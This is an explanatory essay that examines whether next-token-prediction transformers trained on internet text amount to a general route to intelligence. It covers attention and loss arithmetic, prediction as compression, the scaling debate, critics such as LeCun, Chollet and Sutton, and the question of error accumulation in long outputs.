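# Is a transformer pretrained on internet text a general solution, and where are its limits?

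## What the recipe is and what "general solution" can mean

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 start from the same recipe. Developers train a very large transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) in a broad sample of internet text. They then train the resulting large language model further, by imitation and by reward, and add software that gives it tools.

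Researchers disagree about whether this recipe is a general solution to the problem of building intelligent systems. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the word "general", which covers at least four different claims, some of which can be true of a system while others are false.

### Tokens, attention and loss

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The usual way to choose the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Frequent words end up as one token each, and rare words split into several. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's GPT-2, whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens was built from the 256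 possible bytes. Since any text file is a string of bytes, GPT-2 could assign a probability to text in any language or notation.

The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation within a layer that moves information between positions. From each vector the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them as follows:

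$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at each position is the weighted average of the values.

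Suppose each word in "Anna dropped her cup" is one token, and the scores at the position of "her" are 2 for "Anna", 0 for "dropped" and 1 for "her" itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Two thirds of what flows into that position comes from "Anna", so the vector for "her" now carries information about whose cup it is. The word "cup" gets no weight because a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. Without the mask, the network could copy "cup" instead of having to predict it from the three words before it.

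The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values, and followed them with a small network that processed each position separately. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the designers added a code for its position to each token's vector. Transformers were faster to train than earlier recurrent networks, which worked through a text one step at a time, because they process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors.

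At the top of the stack, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, to lower the pretraining loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is exp(L). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives its four words these probabilities:

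| Words so far | Next word | Probability | −log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, so the loss is 2.53 and the perplexity about 12.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone picking among 12 or 13 equally likely words. A better model might raise the probability of "chocolate" to 0.08, which would lower the loss to 2.19 and the perplexity to 8.9. No model could bring the loss to zero, because other words, such as "cheese", could also come next. The four probabilities multiply to 0.00004, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence, so a predictor of next tokens is also a model of entire texts.

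Perplexities are comparable only between models that split the same text into the same units. They also measure prediction, not success at a task. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 but named the right word only 53% of the time. Most of its errors were reasonable continuations that could not end a sentence. When Radford and colleagues filtered common function words out of its predictions, accuracy rose to 63% with no change to the model.

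### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training changes this behaviour. Developers usually begin by training the base model on chosen examples of good answers, with the same next-token loss. Then they apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. They put the finished model in a harness, which is software that lets it run code, search, keep notes and take many turns on one task.

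Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. This division assumes that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining has already put in, which researchers dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as people intend) together. A finished assistant's test score therefore reflects the combined effect of pretraining, post-training and the harness, and it takes separate experiments to find out how much of the score the recipe explains.

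### From translation to foundation models

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. From English to German, it beat every earlier system by more than 2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They also trained a transformer to parse English sentences, which it did well with little tuning, and planned to apply the design to images, audio and video. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that nobody at the time foresaw what the design would become, and attributes its later dominance to its ability to train in parallel on ordinary hardware and to the enormous amount of training text on the internet.

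*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced GPT-1, which kept only the transformer's decoder and was trained to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. It reached a perplexity of 18.4 on those books. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of this pretrained network for each task, adding an output layer and training it further on labelled examples. GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. On one of the smaller datasets, which had 2,490 examples of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56%, against 61.7% for an older design.

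GPT-2 did away with the copies. Radford and colleagues observed that text can contain a task along with its answer. A web page that quotes a French sentence and then gives the English demonstrates translation, and predicting the English well requires some ability to translate. Training on labelled answers uses the same loss as training on whole documents, but over fewer of the tokens, so a network that reached the lowest possible loss on the documents would also reach it on the answers. The team acknowledged that this leaves open whether real training can get near that point. They called the hoped-for result unsupervised multitask learning, meaning that the network would learn many tasks without labelled data for any of them.

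To test the idea, the GPT-2 researchers collected the text behind 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted, about 8 million documents in all. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. With no further training, it beat the previous best on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets. It scored 55 on a reading test built from conversations, where people score 89. That matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-2 was weak at summarization and translation. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, it wrote summaries that barely outscored three sentences picked at random. It translated French into English at 11.5 BLEU, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. It was surprising that it could translate at all, because the researchers had removed the non-English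 pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. They judged GPT-2's performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, enlarged the design more than a hundredfold. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Users set a task by writing an instruction, often with 10 to 100 solved examples, and then the new case into the context window, which held 2,048 tokens. The model continued the pattern with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after several. The last score equalled or beat that of every fine-tuned system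 that also worked without looking anything up. Larger models tended to benefit more from examples, although GPT-3 still struggled on several tests of inference and reading comprehension. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether such a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

More than a hundred researchers at Stanford named this class of systems "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it hides that the models are unfinished and need adaptation.

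### Four claims in one phrase

People who call the recipe a general solution, or deny that it is one, may have any of these in mind:

- One architecture works on any kind of data. The same design, trained afresh each time, can handle text, images, sound or proteins.
- One training run gives ability at many tasks.
- The system learns new skills efficiently, from little experience.
- Scaling the recipe is sufficient. With more parameters, data and computation, and no new foundation, it will reach every cognitive task that people can do.

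The 2017 transformer supports the claim about architecture but not the one about tasks. The network that translated into German could not parse a sentence, and Vaswani and colleagues trained a second network for parsing. By 2021, Bommasani and colleagues listed transformer methods for images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules. A transformer trained only on proteins is further evidence that the architecture is versatile, but it cannot answer a question in English. GPT-1 falls in between. Brown and colleagues pointed out that models like it used one architecture for all tasks but still needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

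Ability at many tasks does not imply efficient learning either. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill alone. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system any level of skill, so the skill reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that would serve for other things, but we can't infer the same of a chess program, which reached that skill in a different way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, with more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has already met. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less knowledge and needed less experience.

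GPT-3 does poorly on that definition if all of its pretraining counts as practice. Reading 250 words a minute without stopping, a person would need about 1,700 years to get through 300 billion tokens, and the text includes many translations, sums and quiz questions. But GPT-3 could also use an invented word correctly after one definition, which looks like quick learning. How well it meets the definition depends on how much of the pretraining text was practice for the task in question. *PotARCin* (2026), a study that uses Chollet's own puzzles, counts only the few demonstrations that come with each puzzle as experience. A stricter count would add every similar puzzle in the training data, but for most models nobody outside the developer can make that count. Quick learning can also occur without much skill. A two-year-old picks up words and games from a handful of examples but is competent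 at very little.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. A system can outdo an educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks and still score near the bottom on the unfamiliar puzzles of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI. This was true of many systems in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version. The example still shows that the two claims are distinct, though it no longer describes the best models. The same paper objects that Chollet's approach may tie intelligence too closely to one class of puzzle. Breadth is also hard to measure. Kearns notes that paraphrasing an arithmetic problem or changing a name in it can sharply shift a model's score, and that people who rely on a model care whether it can do mathematics, which no single benchmark score establishes.

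The sufficiency claim is the strongest of the four and also the vaguest. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a lawyer's argument against the claim, describes its supporters as expecting that more parameters, data and computation will approach general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". That phrase leaves unclear which changes the claim allows. No result could refute the claim if every change to the transformer counts as a refinement, but if no additions are allowed, nobody is testing it, because the leading developers all add reinforcement learning and tools. The claim is useful only if its supporters specify in advance which additions would count as a new foundation.

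Sufficiency could also fail while the other three claims held. A transformer might handle every kind of data, perform thousands of tasks and solve new puzzles from a few examples, but retain nothing from one month to the next. It could not do a job that requires learning how a company works over a year. If no amount of scaling fixed this but a different memory mechanism did, the recipe would be insufficient.

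### General over which problems?

Each of these claims must be limited to a range of problems because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert proved the theorem for learning in 1996 and extended it to optimisation with William Macready in 1997.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees six of the labels and must guess the other two. The missing pair can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four are equally likely, any guess gets both labels right in one case, one label right in two cases and neither right in the remaining case, for an average of one correct label out of two. Finding a pattern in the six known labels doesn't improve that average, because each missing label is as likely to break the pattern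 as to follow it.

In the actual world, some continuations are more likely than others, because objects persist, grammar stays fairly stable, and the same physics holds in different places. Most of the problems in the theorem's average are noise with no pattern to find, and they don't arise in practice. So the theorem rules out a learner that is general over all conceivable problems, but it doesn't settle how general a learner can be over the problems that do arise in our world. It applies equally to brains and transformers, so it can't be used to argue for one against the other. Chollet draws a similar boundary. By generality he means adapting to new tasks across the range of human experience. He separates this from universality, which would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe, and which he does not consider a reasonable goal.

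Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly over that distinction in December 2025. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only think of themselves as general; for instance, they are far worse than machines at chess. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he wrote that brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

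LeCun's chess example is correct but settles little, because it shows that people are not universal, and Hassabis had not said they were. Hassabis's reply assumes "enough time, memory and data", so it leaves out efficiency, which Chollet's definition measures. What a network could compute in principle may also differ from what training leads it to compute.

The two men were closer on sufficiency. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that January that both had said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis had described current systems as "nowhere near" it. Yet The Decoder reported later in 2026 that Hassabis believes artificial general intelligence is possible within five years. The two positions are compatible if he expects the missing pieces to be developed in that time.

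## The case that predicting text at scale is a general method

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives prediction a much larger role than LeCun and Hassabis, who both doubt that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he wrote that modern AI's techniques for particular abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. He treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent terms.

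The case has four steps, which come from different people. First, predicting text and compressing it are the same task. Second, predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. Third, general methods that can use more computation have beaten hand-built ones. Fourth, the same method applies to anything people can write as tokens.

### Prediction as compression

If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that token, so doubling the probability shortens the code by one bit. In Raschka's sentence "I really like chocolate", the four words had probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02. Their code lengths are 3.3, 4.3, 1.3 and 5.6 bits, or 14.6 bits in all. Storing the same sentence as plain text, at 8 bits per character, takes 184 bits.

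Arithmetic coding turns these numbers into a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first words in proportion to their probabilities, so "I" gets a stretch 0.10 wide. It then divides that stretch among the possible second words, and so on. After four words the remaining interval is 0.00004 wide, and 15 binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. A decoder that has the same model and the number of words can repeat the divisions to recover the sentence. *tufazip* (He, 2026) points out that the total code length is the training loss in bits, so anyone who trains a next-token predictor is also training a compressor.

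Greene (2026) measured how well Alibaba's Qwen3 models compress text in *Compression and Intelligence*, and compared them with two ordinary compression programs, gzip and zstd. The test texts included news articles and an encyclical that appeared after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

| Text | gzip | zstd | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
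|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles from 2026 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Papal encyclical, May 2026 | 2.74 | 2.38 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 3.25 | 2.11 | 1.87 |

However, the decoder needs the model too. The smallest model's weights take up 600 megabytes, and the news sample was one megabyte. Greene estimates that, with the weights counted, this model would beat zstd only on files of about 2.9 gigabytes or more.

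One way to avoid the problem is to send no weights. The encoder and the decoder start from the same untrained network and make the same updates to it as they process the text, so the size of the compressed file is the sum of the losses along the way. Tommy He used a variant of this method in tufazip to shrink a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, including the decoder and a small pretrained starting network. The entry took second place on a benchmark that has run for more than 20 years. A network that learns faster produces a smaller file, which brings compression close to what Chollet means by intelligence. The usual pretraining loss doesn't measure how much text the network needed to reach it.

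A compressor can also be used to generate text. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) did this with gzip by choosing whichever continuation added least to the compressed length. Primed with Shakespeare, it produced speakers' names in the right layout and lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Since even gzip can do this, the argument for generality has to rest on how well a system compresses.

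*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within an error of 2, to compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text sorts before another, so does its code. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography assumes that they exist. The result is narrower than the common slogan, repeated by Barry, that every compressor is a predictor.

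Predicting text can be harder than compressing it or producing it. For example, a file might give the product of two huge primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the file only had to multiply, and a compressor that has the whole file can store the primes and recompute the product. A predictor working from left to right reaches the product first, and would have to factor it to predict the primes.

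### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument for the second step in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. He described a complicated detective novel with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective announces who committed the crime, and the next word is a name. A reader who has learned only the style can narrow that word down to the characters' names, but has to work out who committed the crime to predict it any better.

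The likely next move in the record of a chess game depends on where the pieces stand, and the number after an equals sign depends on the sum before it. In both cases the next token depends on something the text doesn't state directly, and a predictor without information about it has to spread its probability over more options.

For an ideal predictor, there is a theorem behind this. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor, M, that considers every computer program that could have produced the text so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. If a computable process μ produced the text x, then

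$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) + c$$

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that process and c is a constant that does not depend on the text. The left side is the predictor's code length for x. It exceeds the code length of someone who knew the true process by a fixed charge at most, however long the text is. Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, reported that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thinks of pretraining as compression in this tradition. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, which would have to weigh infinitely many programs, and the theorem gives no guarantee about a transformer trained by small adjustments to its weights.

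### What an average can hide

The weak point in Sutskever's argument is the phrase "well enough". Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that gives each suspect the same probability has a loss of 3.32 bits on the culprit's name. A model that has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits. Solving the case therefore lowers the loss over the whole book by about 3.2 bits. Raising the probability of every other token by a tenth of one percent of its value would lower it by about 144 bits, roughly 45 times as much, and a model could do that with no information about the crime.

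A model can therefore have low average loss and still do badly on the few tokens that matter most to a story. GPT-2's results on LAMBADA were an early sign of this. It cut perplexity more than tenfold but still missed almost half of the final words. *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), by Lizhe Fang and colleagues, isolated the tokens that a model predicts much better when it has the whole document than when it has only the most recent part. The name of a culprit is this kind of token. Lower loss on these tokens went with higher scores on long-document tests (a correlation of −0.96), while ordinary perplexity, which averages over all tokens, was a poor guide to those scores.

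A model can also name the culprit in a detective novel without reasoning from the clues. Reviews and forum posts reveal the endings of famous novels, and genre conventions reduce the number of likely suspects. A confident correct prediction is good evidence of reasoning only if the book is new and neither shortcut works.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, offers a reply to the averaging problem. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and stock phrases, it has little left to gain from them. Any further fall in loss has to come from the tokens that depend on facts, consistency and reasoning, so the last reductions in loss, each a fraction of a bit, are the hardest to achieve and the most valuable. Tracking who knew what, and when, also helps a model predict millions of other texts, so the training signal for this skill is much larger than it would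 be from one novel alone.

This is a good reply, though it depends on training getting that far. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is noise that no model could remove, as Pachocki concedes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he names: this "unknown floor", comparing laboratories, connecting perplexity to concrete evaluations, and accounting for advances outside pretraining.

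In practice, models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Tommy He cites *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024), in which language models that compressed new text better also had higher average benchmark scores. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still matches models' perceived performance in real use. But these are correlations between averages, and they can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which loss. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale each capability would fall. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at somewhat lower loss but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

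### More computation and more kinds of data

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern two decades later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later became the dominant method. Each time, built-in knowledge helped in the short run but later held back progress, while computation kept getting cheaper.

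The path from GPT-1 to GPT-3 fits this pattern well. But the general methods Sutton recommended were search and learning, and the programs that won at chess and Go did not work by predicting internet text. His history supports learning at scale over hand-coding, but it doesn't show what a system should learn from. A critic can also use the essay to argue against pretraining on internet text, because that text is largely a record of what people have already found out. Sutton has since criticised language models.

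Branwen's scaling hypothesis is more specific. The strong form is that once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply uniformly to many kinds of data, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data and tasks at once. He was writing just after GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning. The hypothesis comes close to the sufficiency claim, and it is bolder than anything in *The Bitter Lesson*, which doesn't say that any existing architecture is the last one needed.

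The argument extends beyond text because software can also turn other data into tokens. It can cut an image into patches and replace each patch with the nearest entry in a numbered list, or round the angle of a robot's joint to one of a few hundred values. A developer can then train a model on the resulting sequence with the same loss used for text. Models trained mainly on text can even compress images and sound. If the first three steps of the argument hold for text, they should hold for these sequences too.

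Data that can be written as tokens may still be hard to predict. The file of primes consists of ordinary digits, but no known method can efficiently predict the primes from their product. Developers also need records to train a model on, and an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse may leave little trace in any file.

### Inferring general intelligence from breadth

A different argument relies on what the finished models can do and makes no claim about compression. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues, four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, concluded that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and looked for abilities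 in many fields with real strength in each. They did not require perfection or mastery of everything, which no individual person has, nor a humanlike design or superhuman ability, which are separate from general intelligence.

Johnson, in the University of California's account of the work, sets out their three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
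- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. For the lowest tier, they could point to a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They argued that no single result is decisive, but that people credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence and without examining anyone's brain. They concluded that the same standard should apply to machines.

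Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, objected that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argued that this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without attributing understanding to them, and that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the principle could not fully explain.

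The asymmetry is real, but this test is too strict. Optimisation explains how the network got its weights but explains little about what they do. We can't tell from it whether a model adds two numbers by recalling similar sums or by carrying digits, just as we can't tell from natural selection how a brain adds. And if having a complete mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, then people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience was complete.

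The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, hold a good reply to every possible typed input, yet no one would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and a careful judge weighs it with everything else known about the source. Similarly, a shopper who learns that a store may be selling convincing imitation fruit should stop trusting a quick glance.

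Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^4701 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, while the visible universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A network that handles new inputs with billions of parameters must be exploiting structure in those inputs, so the compression argument gives Chen and colleagues some support. Maudlin replies that a compact system can still be unintelligent, but his example, language models, assumes the point in dispute. He is still right that how a model arrives at its answers is relevant evidence.

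Other critics objected to the definition. Daniel Story noted in the same discussion that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans, although people do some cognitive tasks with their bodies. Chen and colleagues had also compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while answering only when asked. Will Conner found this hasty and thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. The blog post *Turing cycles* rejects the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of interconnected abilities and that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

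Chen and colleagues disagree outright with Chollet about learning efficiency. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one year. That is true of chess, but Chollet would want to know how well the two would learn a different game, and the faster learner would probably do better.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their evidence concerns finished assistants, so it doesn't show how much of the achievement belongs to prediction.

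### Does prediction suffice, or only come first?

The strong version of the case is that a good enough text predictor needs nothing else. The moderate version is that prediction is the foundation, which developers build on with reward training, tools and memory.

Sutskever came close to the strong version in 2023, when he argued that next-token prediction could enable models to surpass human performance. By November 2025 he was saying that the age of scaling had given way to a new age of research. Leading developers no longer seem to act on the strong version, since they all add reinforcement learning and tools.

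Pachocki holds a moderate view that gives pretraining most of the credit. According to The Decoder, he told *Nature* that pretraining builds a "world model" and that a second phase of training follows. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described reasoning training as "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, which implies that they already had it. He also maintains that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression.

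OpenAI's own record makes that last claim hard to accept for the period from 2023 to late 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the losses OpenAI published for 13 base models, measured on the company's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that perplexity misses "at least half the picture". Pachocki could answer that reasoning training in those years drew out what GPT-4 had already learned in pretraining, and the loss figures are consistent with both accounts.

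Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much of models' progress came from better prediction and how much from other sources. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used a linear fit to predict each model's score on a combined benchmark index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that progress (between 35% and 75%) would have happened without better prediction.

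The estimate is evidence against the strong version of the claim, but it still attributes a large share to prediction. It is rough because the release date stands in for anything that changed over those 18 months, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. He also points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable, so a developer could make perplexity worse without losing much of what people care about.

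Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems even if developers agreed to stop lowering perplexity. Pachocki, by contrast, expects the next surprises to come mainly from better compressors.

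## The case that a different foundation is needed

Pachocki's opponents agree that better compression of text will not be enough, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn how the world works from video. Rich Sutton and David Silver want systems that learn from the results of their own actions. François Chollet and Gary Marcus each want something closer to ordinary computer programs. Ilya Sutskever wants a better learning method but declines to describe it. Some of these remedies conflict. For instance, Marcus would build symbolic machinery into AI systems, which Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson* partly to warn against.

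### LeCun: predicting states instead of tokens

LeCun doubts language models mainly because text leaves out most of how the physical world works. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said that AI can pass exams but that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere, no household robot, and no machine that can do what a house cat does (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026). He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through vision as all the text on the internet contains.

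He also objects to predicting raw data. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video model can't do this for every possible next frame. Even a patch of 16 by 16 grey pixels, with 256 shades each, can take about 10^616 forms. If the model outputs a single best guess for each pixel instead, the picture blurs. Suppose a pixel will be either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. Guessing black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25, so training pushes the model towards grey.

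LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For video, it works roughly like this:

1. The software hides part of a clip, such as the second after someone lets go of a bottle.
2. An encoder network turns the visible part, x, into a vector.
3. Another encoder turns the hidden part, y, into a vector of the same kind.
4. A predictor network takes the first vector, along with a note z that describes what to predict, and guesses the second vector.
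5. Training adjusts the networks to make the guess more accurate.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L = \lVert P(E(x), z) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert^2$$

where E and Ē are the encoders and P is the predictor. Nobody can foresee where each drop will land when the bottle hits the floor. An encoder that recorded the drops would only add to the error, so training pushes it to leave them out and keep what is predictable, such as the fall itself. If z describes an action, a robot can use the predictor to compare several actions before it moves, and choose the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

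The system can also minimise the loss without learning anything, because the predictor is always right if both encoders output the same vector for every clip. Designers can prevent this collapse by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or by penalising vectors that vary too little from clip to clip. Another difficulty is that unpredictable details can matter a great deal. The next card in a poker game is hard to predict, but players still need to take it into account. Losses are also harder to compare between JEPA models than between language models, because each JEPA encoder defines its own scale.

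Blurring affects models that output one average guess. A model can avoid it by predicting probabilities for coded image patches or by drawing one possible picture at a time, so blurring is a weaker argument against the recipe than it may seem. *Atlas* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, describes a world model that generates up to a minute of sharp video. The model is a transformer pretrained on text, images, video and 3D data, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more computation. So a developer can accept LeCun's point about text and still keep much of the recipe.

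At least one of LeCun's predictions about text has failed. In 2022 he said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table will move when someone pushes the table, and that even a much larger successor to GPT-3 would not learn this. Language models could soon predict correctly what happens to the object. Text evidently contains more indirect information about the physical world than he expected, although describing physical events is still far short of being able to act on them, for example by catching a falling bottle.

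### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has also argued since 2023 that generating text one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of being an error, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate of e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is free of errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. To get a 1,000-token answer right half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 0.0007, and longer answers would require a lower rate.

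The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are spread evenly is wrong, because most tokens are almost fully determined by the ones before them. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens involve a real choice, and the model has a 1% chance of getting each of those wrong, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time.

The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose instead that correct work has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and that work containing a mistake has a 10% chance of being corrected at the next step. The chance that the work is correct then settles at 91%, and is the same after a thousand steps as after a million. An agent that can tell when the work is correct, for example by running a program's tests, can continue until it is.

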